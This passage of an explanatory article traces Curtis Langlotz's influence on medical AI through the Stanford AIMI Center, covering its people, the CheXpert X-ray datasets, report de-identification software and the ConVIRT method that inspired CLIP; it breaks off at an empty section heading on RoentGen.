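# Curtis Langlotz's influence on medical AI through his students and collaborators

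## Langlotz, the Stanford center and the people who worked there

Curtis Langlotz is a radiologist and computer scientist at Stanford University who works on artificial intelligence for medical images. He runs a research laboratory there and directs the Center for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine and Imaging (the AIMI Center), which Stanford's medical school founded in 2018. He shares credit for much of his work with a co-founder of the center, a faculty colleague with a separate laboratory, and younger researchers who have since gone to companies and other institutes. Together they released large collections of hospital images, found ways to train image models on radiologists' reports, and developed tests of whether the resulting systems are accurate and help patients.

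Langlotz recalls in Stanford University's *Academic institutions are where most of the progress will be made*, a November 2025 profile in his own words, that his Stanford master's diploma from the 1980s has the words "Artificial Intelligence" on it. He went on to earn a medical degree and an AI-related doctorate there. According to The Org's *Curtis P. Langlotz*, he did his radiology residency at the University of Pennsylvania, stayed on its faculty for 20 years and took up his Stanford post in 2014. Much of his work has dealt with text rather than images. His official biography, Stanford HAI's *Curtis Langlotz*, lists a book on how to write radiology reports and a leading part in RadLex, a standard vocabulary for the field. The Langlotz Lab's stated aim is to detect disease faster and eliminate diagnostic errors. He was still directing the AIMI Center in July 2026, when he pointed out in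 Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down, because someone has to check which of its findings are false.

### Why radiology suits machine learning

Radiology departments store nearly every scan digitally, along with a radiology report in which a radiologist records what the scan shows and what it probably means. Few other branches of medicine have so many images paired with an expert's written interpretation.

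The makers of a model meant to recognize pneumonia on chest X-rays, for example, need images with labels such as "pneumonia present". The model is a long calculation that uses millions of adjustable numbers to turn an image's pixels into a probability of pneumonia. The training program compares that probability with the label, computes a penalty, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. For an X-ray labeled "pneumonia present", the usual penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave. The penalty is about 0.11 when *p* is 0.9 and about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1, so confident mistakes change the model most. The program goes through the whole collection many times, and the researchers then score the model on images they held back.

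Labeling takes the most work, since a radiologist would need years to tag several hundred thousand images by hand. Software can instead extract labels from the reports that radiologists have already written about each scan. For example, it can turn "No effusion. Patchy opacity at the left base, possibly pneumonia" into the labels "effusion absent" and "pneumonia uncertain" with almost no extra work. But the report gives one reader's opinion, written for another doctor, and software can't recover a finding that the radiologist missed or didn't mention.

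Langlotz says radiology leads medical AI because it has a great deal of digital data, neural networks are very good at processing images, and the data are relatively objective. In the 2025 profile, he says the Stanford hospital alone holds 1.8 petabytes of radiology data. An older biography, Stanford Medicine's *Curtis Langlotz*, gives 1.5 petabytes for over 20 million imaging studies. Langlotz, Kim and colleagues (2024) report in *Developing a Research Center for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* that about 76% of the more than 900 medical AI tools on the US Food and Drug Administration's list in mid-2024 were for radiology.

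That paper also describes the obstacles. Medical images are often three-dimensional, or four-dimensional when they show change over time, and clinical notes have their own terminology and phrasing, so methods developed for ordinary photographs and web text do not carry over directly. Open data and open software had driven AI everywhere else, but hospitals restrict access to their data to protect patients. This kept scans from computer scientists with good ideas, and the radiologists who had the scans often could not write the software.

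### How the center brings people together

Stanford set up the AIMI Center to close that gap. The departments of radiology, pathology and medicine provided the initial funding, and Langlotz and colleagues say the late Sam Gambhir was instrumental in creating it. A faculty director and a codirector lead the center, with a paid staff of four, one of them half-time: an executive director, a computing manager, a project manager and an assistant. Volunteer associate directors oversee themes such as research and education, ethics and policy, and data science.

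Centers at Stanford generally do not hire their own professors. Faculty in ordinary departments can instead become "affiliated faculty" of a center and use its services. By 2024, AIMI had more than 200 affiliated faculty from 20 departments, including anesthesia and urology, and about a third of them were active in research projects with outside funding. Langlotz put the number of affiliates at over 250 in November 2025. Affiliation is a loose tie, so a paper by an AIMI-affiliated professor did not necessarily come from Langlotz's group.

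The project course, called the Healthcare AI Bootcamp, makes for closer contact. A postdoctoral researcher runs it with advice from several of the core faculty. On the first day, clinicians present medical problems and data that might help solve them. Students with machine learning skills form teams around the problems and work on them for one or two academic quarters, for course credit. The clinicians get programming expertise at no extra cost, and in return they act as medical experts, label data and lead trials of what the students build. The students get a problem they think matters to society. More than 100 students had been through the center's project-based programs when Langlotz and colleagues described the programs.

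Most student projects are never used in patient care, but the first bootcamp project was. It produced algorithms that identify patients at high risk of dying within a year, so that staff can talk with them in time about the care they want. Stanford used the algorithms in three care settings, where they have reached about 6,000 patients, and the share with a plan for that care on record rose from 3% to over 25%. This is a before-and-after comparison, and the increase reflects the work of the care teams as much as the quality of the predictions.

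The center also funds research. In 2019 it gave seven projects $75,000 each for one year, mostly for work on imaging, reasoning that large public funders want to see preliminary results before they commit. Five of the seven then won grants totaling $7.2 million from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Two were R01s, the standard large research grant; two were R21s, which pay for exploratory work; and one was a K99/R00, which supports a young scientist's move from a postdoctoral post to a faculty job.

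Langlotz and colleagues call this a 15:1 return, but seven times $75,000 is $525,000, which makes it just under 14:1. A more important problem is that a center naturally backs the projects that look strongest, so some of the five would probably have won NIH money without the seed grant. Langlotz and colleagues concede the general point near the end of the paper, when they say that a rigorous evaluation would have to compare the Stanford model with the alternatives at other institutions.

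From 2021 the grants rose to $100,000 a year for two years, with matching funds from the pathology department and from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Six projects shared $1.2 million. A separate program gave cloud computing time to 15 projects. The center also helped to move Stanford's radiology images from 2011 onward into a research archive that links them to patients' health records, and it built a mock reading room with working hospital software where researchers can test algorithms with radiologists. Five years in, the center still depended on funding from departments, donors, grants and industry partners.

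### Lungren and Chaudhari, the faculty colleagues

Stanford University's *Matthew Lungren* lists Lungren as co-founder and co-director of the center. He was never Langlotz's student. He joined Stanford's radiology faculty in 2014, the same year as Langlotz, and rose from assistant to associate professor while running a service in pediatric interventional radiology, which treats children through image-guided procedures. Langlotz credits him with the idea of making Stanford's images available to outsiders, which took a couple of years to get through the university's approvals.

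Lungren left the full-time faculty in 2021. He worked at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, before joining Microsoft, according to Microsoft's *Matthew Lungren*. The Org's *Matthew Lungren M.D., Mph* dates the Amazon job to the first half of 2022 and the move to Microsoft to July of that year. At Microsoft he became chief scientific officer for health and life sciences. According to another version of Stanford University's *Matthew Lungren*, his teams put into production medical models that combine several kinds of data, and he led the health side of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. He later became an AI adviser in the office of the chief technology officer.

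Lungren has since left both Microsoft jobs. On August 19, 2026, Eon (2026) announced that he had joined its board. The Denver company's software searches radiology reports for unexpected findings and tracks whether patients get follow-up care. The announcement lists his current academic posts, an adjunct professorship at Stanford and a part-time clinical practice at the University of California, San Francisco, but no new full-time employer.

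Akshay Chaudhari is the other senior colleague. He trained as an engineer and earned a doctorate at Stanford in 2017 for work on new methods of magnetic resonance imaging for joints and muscles, then stayed as a postdoctoral fellow in radiology. He is now an assistant professor and AIMI's associate director of research and education. He also heads his own laboratory, the Machine Intelligence in Medical Imaging group, whose Stanford Medicine page lists nine postdoctoral researchers and eight doctoral students. Work from that laboratory is Chaudhari's, even when Langlotz is a co-author.

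The two groups overlap a good deal. Merlin, a model for reading CT scans, lists both men as authors. In the 2025 profile, Langlotz described another joint project, which applies the training methods behind ChatGPT to a very large store of anonymized Stanford patient data. He estimated that general-purpose systems train on about 100 times as much data as medical ones, a gap the two laboratories want to narrow.

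### The students and younger researchers

Yuhao Zhang is the clearest case of a Langlotz student, though Langlotz shares the credit with Christopher Manning, a leading researcher in computer processing of language. Zhang writes in *Yuhao Zhang* that the two jointly advised his Stanford doctorate. His thesis work dealt with language processing and its uses in medicine. The advisers suited the subject rather well, since Manning knew language models and Langlotz knew what radiologists mean when they write. ConVIRT, a method that trains an image model on the text of reports instead of on labels, dates from this period.

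Zhang then left medicine, so any later influence ConVIRT had on medical AI came through other people. After working on search tools for businesses in Amazon's AWS AI group, Zhang joined the founding team of Samaya AI and was still on its technical staff in September 2025, according to the company's *Samaya's Vision*. Samaya AI builds AI for financial services and had raised $43.5 million by May 2025, according to Kahn (2025), *Samaya AI, startup building AI for financial services, raises $43.5 million*.

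Sarah Hooper also had two advisers, Langlotz and the computer scientist Christopher Ré. Hooper researched deep learning for medical images, which by 2024 had led to a post as a research scientist at the NIH (Hooper, *Sarah Hooper*). At least two people influence a method developed in a jointly advised doctorate like Hooper's or Zhang's, and a list of advisers doesn't show how much each contributed.

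Pierre Chambon's formal relation to Langlotz is harder to establish. Chambon was first author of the papers on RoentGen, a model that generates artificial chest X-rays from written descriptions, and on software that removes patients' identities from radiology reports. Langlotz co-authored both. The entry *Pierre Chambon* in The Org, a commercial directory, lists a job as machine learning researcher at the AIMI Center and master's degrees from Stanford and CentraleSupélec, a French engineering school. The entry is weak evidence for the job title, though it fits the publications, and it does not show that Chambon was Langlotz's doctoral student.

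Chambon later moved to another subject for a doctorate in Paris. A February 2024 record, EDITE de Paris' *Controllable Code Generation* (2024), lists Chambon as starting a project on programs that write software, under Benoît Sagot of the French computing institute Inria and jointly with Meta's research laboratory FAIR. Chambon's papers since then have nothing to do with hospitals. Chambon, Roziere and colleagues (2025), in *BigO(Bench)*, tested whether language models can write code whose running time and memory use grow no faster than a set rate, and found that the models did this poorly. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, trained models to write faster programs. Chambon was still at Meta and Inria when that paper came out in July 2026.

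Jean-Benoit Delbrouck worked with Langlotz on the computer analysis and scoring of radiology reports and has stayed in medicine. Delbrouck's undated personal page, *Jean‑Benoit Delbrouck*, lists two current employers: HOPPR, which builds models for medical imaging, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets for public download. The page describes Delbrouck as "Stanford‑trained" but names no position or supervisor, so "collaborator" is the safe description, and the papers Delbrouck wrote with Langlotz are better evidence of their connection than any title.

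Langlotz also co-advised Juan Manuel Zambrano Chaves, who finished a Stanford doctorate in biomedical data science in 2024 and is now a senior researcher at Microsoft Research, according to Microsoft's *Juanma Zambrano Chaves*. The dissertation argued for what Zambrano Chaves calls comprehensive radiology AI in *PhD Research*. This means using general models that take in images, text and structured data together, rather than a separate tool for each task, and scoring their output automatically and repeatably. The Stanford connection continued after the move to Microsoft. Microsoft's *Reinforcement Learning over Patient Trajectories for Clinical Reasoning in EHR Foundation Models* lists a January 2025 publication with Zambrano Chaves as first author and more than a dozen researchers from Microsoft and elsewhere, including Lungren, Chaudhari and Langlotz.

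## How Stanford's X-rays and scans were released to other researchers

Langlotz says that in 2018 Lungren proposed sharing Stanford's images for noncommercial use only. In Stanford University's 2025 profile, Langlotz names CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, as the first release after about two years of approvals. CheXpert came out in January 2019, which doesn't quite fit that timeline. The discussions may have begun before the center opened, or Langlotz may have been thinking of the wider program that came later.

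The NIH's research hospital shared chest X-rays on this scale before Stanford did. In 2017, it released more than 100,000 of them, from over 30,000 patients, according to Imaging Technology News' *NIH Clinical Center Releases 100,000-Plus Chest X-ray Datasets to Scientific Community* (2017).

### The argument for sharing

Images with expert annotations can cost millions of dollars, so much of the research depended on companies that didn't share their data. In Stanford HAI's *The Open-Source Movement Comes to Medical Datasets* (2021), Lungren argued that "medical data is a public good" and should be open to researchers anywhere, because nobody else can innovate if companies don't share their data.

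Larson, Magnus and colleagues (2020) had already made an ethical case for sharing such data in *Ethics of Using and Sharing Clinical Imaging Data for Artificial Intelligence*. David Larson is a Stanford radiologist, and Lungren and Langlotz were among the five authors. They argue that a hospital collects data to treat the patient, and that once this purpose is fulfilled, neither the patient nor the hospital owns the data in the ordinary sense when someone wants to use them for research. Patients today benefit from what doctors learned from earlier patients, so in their view patients have a duty to let their own records help later ones, provided nobody can tell whose records they are.

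The Radiological Society of North America's *Researchers Unveil Framework for Sharing Clinical Data in AI Era* describes rules that are fairly strict for researchers and rather loose on consent. Hospitals would not need each patient's consent, and patients could not necessarily opt out. Researchers would have to identify themselves and promise not to work out who the patients are. If they came across a name by accident, such as on a necklace in a CT scan, they would have to report it and discard the data as directed. Hospitals could not sell data for profit, but companies could profit from algorithms they built with it.

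The argument depends on de-identification working, because patients have good reason to refuse if strangers can recognize them. Megan Doerr of Sage Bionetworks, an open-science organization, welcomed the framework but raised this concern in *Clinical Data Sharing for AI* (Borfitz, 2020). Doerr said that data become less "de-identified" as researchers can cross-reference more of them, and that scientists should admit they can't promise privacy. Doerr wanted laws to compensate people harmed by misuse and public notice that hospitals are sharing data, but opposed individual opt-outs because they would make the data less representative. The framework did not settle who would pay for the computing, or who would punish researchers who have no institution that could be fined.

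Langlotz was also lead author of a national research plan from a 2018 workshop at the NIH. Its priorities included extracting labels from radiology reports and finding reliable ways to de-identify and share images, according to NIH's *National experts chart roadmap for AI in medical imaging* (2019). Stanford had released CheXpert three months before the plan appeared, so the group was already doing work that the plan recommended. The plan had eleven other authors, including Lungren, and three professional bodies co-sponsored the workshop with an NIH institute.

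### From the hospital archive to a download

*CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of a release. The team added radiologists' reports to the X-rays released in 2019, which had already been selected and partly cleaned for the earlier project.

1. The researchers choose the studies. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, took chest X-rays made at Stanford Hospital between October 2002 and July 2017. A radiologist read 1,000 of the reports to see which findings software could extract.
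2. They clean the image files. Hospitals store scans in a format called DICOM, which attaches a header with details of the patient and the machine. Software cleans the header and people check the result. CheXpert Plus keeps up to 47 fields, such as exposure time. The researchers also have to hide any identifying text in the picture itself.
3. Software finds the identifying words in the reports and replaces them.
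4. People check the text. For CheXpert Plus, the work on the reports took a year and 25 to 30 reviewers. They marked whatever the software had missed, the team replaced that too, and a radiologist went through the full list of originals and substitutes.
5. More software turns each report into labels.
6. The center posts the files under a research use agreement. Users may not use them commercially or pass on copies.

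### The de-identifier

Chambon built the software for the third step with Langlotz and colleagues at Stanford and the University of Pennsylvania. A language model sorts each word or word fragment in the report into a category such as date, patient, hospital or "not identifying". Rules then replace each identifying item with an invented one of the same kind.

Given the invented sentence "The effusion has grown since March 3, 2021, and Dr. Alvarez has told Mary Kent", the software might produce "The effusion has grown since June 17, 2019, and Dr. Novak has told Joan Pratt". If it missed "Alvarez" but blacked out the other names and dates, the remaining name would obviously be real. When the others are replaced with realistic substitutes instead, a reader can't tell which name is real. David Carrell and colleagues described this method, "hiding in plain sight", in 2013, before Chambon's team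 used it.

Recall is the share of real identifiers that such software catches, precision is the share of flagged words that really are identifiers, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Recall matters most for privacy, because a missed name can expose a patient, while a needless replacement only damages the text. According to Stanford AIMI's *stanford-deidentifier-base*, Chambon's team trained the model on 6,193 documents, and its F1 was 97.9% on reports from a hospital included in the training data and 99.6% on reports from a new one. Recall for the core of each identifier was 99.1% at the first hospital.

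CheXpert Plus was a much larger test. Chambon and colleagues counted 853,878 identifiers in its reports, most of them dates and ID numbers. The software missed 23 completely and 841 in part, or about 0.1% in all. Their figure for patient names is a misprint, but the correct number can't be more than 117, given the total. The reviewers read text in which the software's replacements were highlighted, and the count excludes any identifiers that both they and the software missed.

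In *Improving the Performance of Radiology Report De-identification with Large-Scale Training* (2025), Prakash, Attias and colleagues, including Chambon, Delbrouck and Langlotz, retrained the model on far more Stanford text. They added patients' ages as a category and included reports on brain and abdominal scans. F1 rose from 0.993 to 0.996 on Stanford reports but fell from 0.977 to 0.973 on Pennsylvania's. The biggest gains were for rare categories. F1 for patient names at Stanford rose from 0.306 to 0.832, almost entirely because the new model stopped mistaking other words for patient names. Its recall for them fell from 0.821 to 0.793, a difference of about three of the 106 name fragments in the test. A patient's name tagged as a doctor's counts as a miss, even though the software still replaces it.

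Prakash and colleagues also compared the model with commercial cloud tools. It scored 0.960, against 0.754 for Amazon's, 0.747 for Microsoft's and 0.632 for Google's. But the test design favored Stanford's model. To protect patients, the researchers sent the companies' tools reports with substitute names, and they used the Stanford model's own decisions about what was identifying as the answer key. They also had to match Amazon's and Google's single category for people's names to separate categories for patients and staff. The Stanford model may well be better, but these scores can't show by how much.

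Other laboratories have adopted the model. Langlotz and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it had been used over 10 million times, and its public page showed about 1.3 million downloads in a single month of 2026. Automated systems often fetch the same file repeatedly, so these counts don't show how many hospitals rely on it. The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), a national imaging repository funded by the NIH, helped pay for the software and hosts its code.

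### CheXpert and its "uncertain" label

Andrew Ng's Machine Learning Group, in Stanford's computer science department, led CheXpert. Jeremy Irvin and Pranav Rajpurkar were joint first authors, and Lungren and Ng were joint last authors, a position usually held by senior researchers. Langlotz was seventeenth of 20 authors. The release contained 224,316 X-rays from 65,240 patients, with labels for 14 observations. Twelve are abnormalities, such as pneumonia, a fracture or fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion). The other two are "support devices" and "no finding".

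The labeling software uses hand-written rules. It searches the summary section of a report for phrases that radiologists had listed, then classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. A rule that treats "exclude" as a denial would classify "cannot exclude pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) as negative, so Irvin and colleagues made the software look for expressions like "cannot exclude" first and classify them as uncertain. If a report mentions a finding several times, positive mentions override uncertain ones, which override negative ones.

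Uncertain labels are common. For pneumonia they cover 8.3% of studies, against 2.4% with a positive label, so a researcher who throws them out loses most of the possible cases. Irvin and colleagues tried five ways of training with them. The simplest leaves them out of the penalty, which becomes

−Σ [*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)],

where *y* is 1 for present and 0 for absent, *p* is the model's probability, and the sum skips every observation marked uncertain. The other four count "uncertain" as absent, count it as present, let a first model fill in a probability, or treat it as a third answer.

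No single method of handling "uncertain" labels worked best for every condition. For atelectasis, a partly collapsed lung, counting "uncertain" as present gave an AUC of 0.858, against 0.811 for counting it as absent. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Radiologists who write "possible atelectasis" apparently tend to mean that it is present. For an enlarged heart, treating "uncertain" as a third answer worked best. For the other three conditions compared, the differences could have been due to chance. *A review of uncertainty quantification in medical image analysis* (2023) describes CheXpert as the first known dataset with uncertainty annotations of this kind.

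CheXpert also came with a better test than the NIH's collection, whose test labels were generated automatically. Eight radiologists read 500 studies. The majority view of five was taken as the correct answer, and the other three provided a human score for comparison. Ridley reported in *Stanford launches huge dataset of chest x-rays for AI* that Stanford kept these studies hidden and ran a public competition in which teams submitted their code for scoring.

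### CheXpert Plus and the trouble with automatic labels

CheXpert Plus followed in 2024 from Stanford's AIMI Center, with Chambon and Delbrouck as joint first authors and Langlotz as last author. *CheXpert Plus* reports 223,462 image-report pairs from 64,725 patients, though it also gives the number of pairs as 223,228. The dataset has eight details about each patient, including age, sex, race and type of insurance. Researchers can use these to look for unfair results, but each detail also makes a patient a little easier to single out.

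The release also showed that the automatic labels often disagree with what radiologists see in the images. Chambon and colleagues found that the original labels had an F1 score of 0.92 against those of radiologists who had read the reports, but only 0.35 against those of radiologists who had looked at the images. A newer labeling program scored between 0.34 and 0.44, depending on which part of the report it used. The software labeled the reports accurately, but the reports did not list everything in the images. Chambon and colleagues conclude that such labels might not be reliable for training image models, which is what most people had used CheXpert for.

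These scores probably make the problem look worse than it is. The image test had just 154 studies, the average gives rare findings as much weight as common ones, and every "uncertain" counted as "present". But it is a real difficulty that reports leave many findings unmentioned. Irvin and colleagues list 128,931 studies as negative for atelectasis. In CheXpert Plus, which counts by image, only 1,326 images have a report that rules it out, and for 155,026 the report doesn't mention it, so most of the "negatives" a model trains on are cases where the radiologist didn't mention atelectasis.

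### Size, hosting and the price for companies

In August 2021 the center and Microsoft launched a platform to host the datasets. It could also host other institutions' images, and it offered optional cloud computing. Lungren, who moved to Microsoft the following year, said at the time that the center had nine datasets with over 1 million images. In 2024 Langlotz and colleagues counted over 384,000 images in 20 datasets. The number of datasets had grown, so the two counts must use different methods, possibly because a CT scan can count as one image or as several hundred slices. CheXpert makes up more than half of the 2024 total.

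Researchers now download the data through another service, Redivis, according to Stanford AIMI's *AIMI Shared Datasets*. Noncommercial research is still free, but companies need a commercial license. The original terms banned commercial use, so a company could study CheXpert but not build a product from it, even though the center wants its work to reach patients. In 2024, Langlotz and colleagues planned to charge companies a fee to help cover the program's costs, and in November 2025 Langlotz said the first commercial licensing program had begun.

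This may conflict with the 2020 framework, under which it is unethical for hospitals to sell data for profit. But Larson told Borfitz that a reasonable access fee was acceptable as long as no company got exclusive rights. A fee would meet that standard if it were set to cover costs rather than to match what companies are willing to pay.

### What other researchers did with the data

The clearest benefit of open data is that it lets outsiders check other people's models. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) at Imperial College London used 127,118 CheXpert images to examine a proprietary foundation model, a large model for others to adapt. Its developers had trained it on over 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. The researchers could send it images but could not see inside it, so they trained small disease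 detectors on its output and compared the results by sex and race.

They scored each detector by its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. Compared with the average over all groups, the score for recognizing an X-ray with no abnormality was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women, and the score for pleural effusion was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients. An ordinary model trained on CheXpert had smaller gaps and did better overall, but it had the advantage of training all its layers on images from the same hospital. The audit treated CheXpert's automatic labels as the correct answers, despite their faults. Even so, it found a problem the model's developers had not reported, although they had also tested the model on CheXpert.

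Open data also let researchers measure the privacy risk. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker who has someone's medical record can tell if a model was trained on it. This can work because models tend to make slightly more confident predictions on examples they were trained on. Against a public CheXpert model, the attack had an AUC of 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing. In a separate analysis of seven datasets, a few patients in each were far easier to detect than the average patient, and they often included patients from underrepresented groups. The risk was higher with larger models. It was generally lower for CheXpert than for a much smaller collection of skin images.

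The harm looks small for CheXpert, because the attacker must already have the X-ray and learns only that the patient had one taken at Stanford. The same attack on a model trained only on cancer patients would reveal a diagnosis. Knolle and colleagues recommend adding carefully measured noise during training, which limits how much a model can depend on any one person's data.

Another weakness is that all of CheXpert comes from one hospital in California, and models often do worse on patients and machines unlike those they trained on. Langlotz, Kaushal and Altman had studied the wider problem in a 2020 *JAMA* paper on which parts of the United States supplied the patients used to train medical algorithms. The best remedy is data from more places, and other groups did at least as much as Stanford to provide it.

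MIMIC-CXR, from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, came out alongside CheXpert in 2019. It is larger, and its reports were available to researchers years before Stanford's. Its makers used Stanford's CheXpert labeling software, and Stanford's Lungren was a co-author. MIMIC-CXR is still the main dataset for work that pairs images with text. *Language-Guided Segmentation of Medical Images*, a July 2026 review, credits it for the field's maturity and mentions CheXpert as a complement.

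Rajpurkar, joint first author of CheXpert, now runs a laboratory at Harvard and has continued to release X-rays to other researchers. With the company Gradient Health, the laboratory released ReXGradient-160K, which covers 79 sites in three US health systems and is free to download, according to DOTmed's *The Rajpurkar Lab and Gradient Health unveil ReXGradient-160K* (2025). It addresses the objection about relying on one hospital better than any chest X-ray dataset Stanford has released. But Rajpurkar worked on CheXpert in Ng's department, so Ng has at least as strong a claim to this influence as Langlotz.

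| Release | Source of the images | Patients | Size | Reports included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, 2017 | NIH Clinical Center | 30,805 | 112,120 images | No |
| CheXpert, 2019 | Stanford | 65,240 | 224,316 images | No |
| MIMIC-CXR, 2019 | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 65,379 | about 377,100 images | Yes |
| CheXpert Plus, 2024 | Stanford | 64,725 | 223,462 images | Yes |
| ReXGradient-160K, 2025 | 79 US sites | over 109,000 | 160,000 studies | Yes |

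Without Stanford's releases, researchers would still have had several hundred thousand chest X-rays to train on. But they would have waited about a year longer, until ReXGradient-160K came out, for a second large public collection of X-rays with English reports. They need two such collections to train a model on one hospital's reports and test it on another's.

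## How radiology reports were used to train image models

In 2020, expert labels were still scarce. Software such as the CheXpert labeler could extract labels from reports in bulk, but it reduced each report to a few fixed categories, and rules written for one hospital's phrasing didn't work well on another's.

Most teams made up for the shortage of labeled medical images by taking a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs of everyday things, and adapting it to X-rays. But a healthy lung and one with early pneumonia look much more alike than a dog and a truck do, so training on photographs is poor preparation for detecting the small differences that matter in radiology.

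Langlotz's student Yuhao Zhang and colleagues used report text directly to train an image model, by making it match X-rays with sentences from their reports. They described the method, ConVIRT, in *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2020), with Christopher Manning and Langlotz as the last two authors. ConVIRT uses contrastive learning, which pulls the numerical representations of matching items together and pushes those of mismatched items apart. Nobody has to label the scans, because the hospital's files already show which report belongs to each one.

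### Matching X-rays with sentences

1. The training program picks 32 image-report pairs at random. From each pair it takes one image, which it crops, flips, tilts, blurs or brightens a little, and one random sentence of the report.
2. An image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, processes the images. A text encoder, already trained on clinical notes, does the same for the sentences. Small extra networks bring both lists to the same length.
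3. The program compares every image with every sentence. That makes 1,024 combinations, of which 32 are true pairs. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point opposite ways.
4. It computes a penalty from these similarities and adjusts both encoders to make the penalty smaller.

For image *i*, the penalty is

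ℓ(image→text) = −ln [ exp(*s*(*i*,*i*)/τ) / Σ exp(*s*(*i*,*k*)/τ) ],

where *s*(*i*,*k*) is the similarity between image *i* and sentence *k*, and the sum runs over all the sentences in the batch. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the true sentence. This is the same −ln *p* as in ordinary training with labels, except that the question is now which sentence belongs to the image.

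The temperature τ sets how strongly a difference in similarity affects the probabilities. Suppose there are only two sentences, and the image has a similarity of 0.8 with the true one and 0.6 with the wrong one. At a temperature of 0.1, the true sentence gets a probability of e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁶), or about 0.88, and the penalty is about 0.13. At a temperature of 1, the probability is only 0.55. At 0.01, it is almost exactly 1, so the penalty is close to zero and the model learns almost nothing from the pair. Zhang and colleagues used 0.1, and their results for finding images by text were much worse at 0.01 and at 1.

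A second penalty works in the other direction and asks which image belongs to a given sentence. The program needs both, because a sentence can be the best match for its image while some other image is a better match for the sentence. The total is

*L* = (1/*N*) Σ [λ ℓ(image→text) + (1 − λ) ℓ(text→image)],

where *N* is the number of pairs and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of each direction.

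One weakness is that "no pleural effusion" is true of many X-rays in a batch, but the method treats it as wrong for all except the one it was paired with.

### How well ConVIRT worked

Zhang and colleagues trained one image encoder on about 217,000 pairs of chest images and reports from MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection, and another on 48,000 pairs of bone images and reports from Rhode Island Hospital's system. They used Stanford's CheXpert only for testing.

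They then tested the encoders on four classification tasks and varied the number of labeled images available for each. The table shows results after they trained the whole network further. COVID-19 scores are percent correct, and the others are AUC on a scale of 100.

| Task | ImageNet start, all labels | ConVIRT start, 10% of labels | ConVIRT start, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 90.8 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
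| Five CheXpert findings | 87.6 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| COVID-19 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 92.4 |
| Abnormal bones | 87.0 | 86.5 | 89.0 |

With a tenth of the labels, ConVIRT performed about as well as ImageNet initialization did with all of them. When both used all the labels, ConVIRT led by only 0.5 to 2.1 points, so it is most useful when few labels are available.

The other two tasks were searches through X-rays that each showed one of eight abnormalities, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. When the search started from an example X-ray, 42.9% of ConVIRT's top ten results showed the same abnormality, compared with 14.4% for the ImageNet network. When it started from a radiologist's description, 57.5% of ConVIRT's top ten results were correct. An older way of using reports, which trains a network to write them, came close to ConVIRT on several classification tasks but was clearly worse at searching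 by image.

### OpenAI's CLIP

ConVIRT had its greatest effect outside medicine. In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a model that matches ordinary pictures with text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP as "a simplified version of ConVIRT trained from scratch".

CLIP's developers trained it on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet, in batches of 32,768 rather than ConVIRT's 32. They also stopped choosing a sentence at random, since many captions had only one, and let the program learn the temperature. CLIP could then sort pictures into categories without labeled examples by checking which category name best fitted each picture. It matched a well-known earlier network on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labeled photographs used to train that network.

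Radford and colleagues trace the penalty to earlier work by Sohn in 2016 and Oord and others in 2018, and credit the ConVIRT team with adapting it to medical images and text. OpenAI first tried predicting captions word by word, then switched to contrastive training because it needed far less computing. Contrastive methods were spreading quickly in 2020, so someone would probably have tried them on web captions before long. Still, OpenAI says it simplified ConVIRT's design, which is unusually direct evidence of influence. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) formally published ConVIRT, under the same title, more than a year after CLIP came out.

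### Are sentences better than labels?

Zhang and colleagues never made the obvious comparison between ConVIRT and a network pretrained on labels extracted from the same reports. Silva-Rodríguez, Dolz and Ben Ayed made this comparison at ÉTS Montréal in *A Reality Check of Vision-Language Pre-training in Radiology* (2025). They trained the same type of image network on chest X-rays, using either text with CLIP's loss or ordinary labels, and tested the resulting networks on seven datasets.

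The label-trained network averaged 50.4% and the text-trained one 49.7% when each had 16 labeled examples per category for the final task. The label-trained network also improved more when the researchers added a third collection of X-rays. Training on text therefore gave no average benefit, even though it requires a second encoder and more computing.

Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues also found that researchers had "overestimated" how well such models recognize diseases they had not trained on. Earlier studies had tested whether models could distinguish COVID-19 from healthy lungs, using a description that mentioned opacities and consolidation. Both findings were already in the models' training data, and both occur in other lung diseases. When Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues added two more categories, the accuracy of one published model, MedKLIP, fell from 82.9% to 32.5%. Random guessing among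 the four categories would give 25%.

The study is good evidence against the stronger claims for training on text, but it doesn't show that reports are less valuable. The labels came from reports too, so the study compares two ways of using the same text. Its design also put the text method at something of a disadvantage. The researchers had no reports for the CheXpert images, so they made sentences from the labels, and those sentences can't contain more information than the labels. They did not test ConVIRT's own encoder. Their best average result came from a method that used labels and sentences together.

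### RoentGen and artificial X-rays

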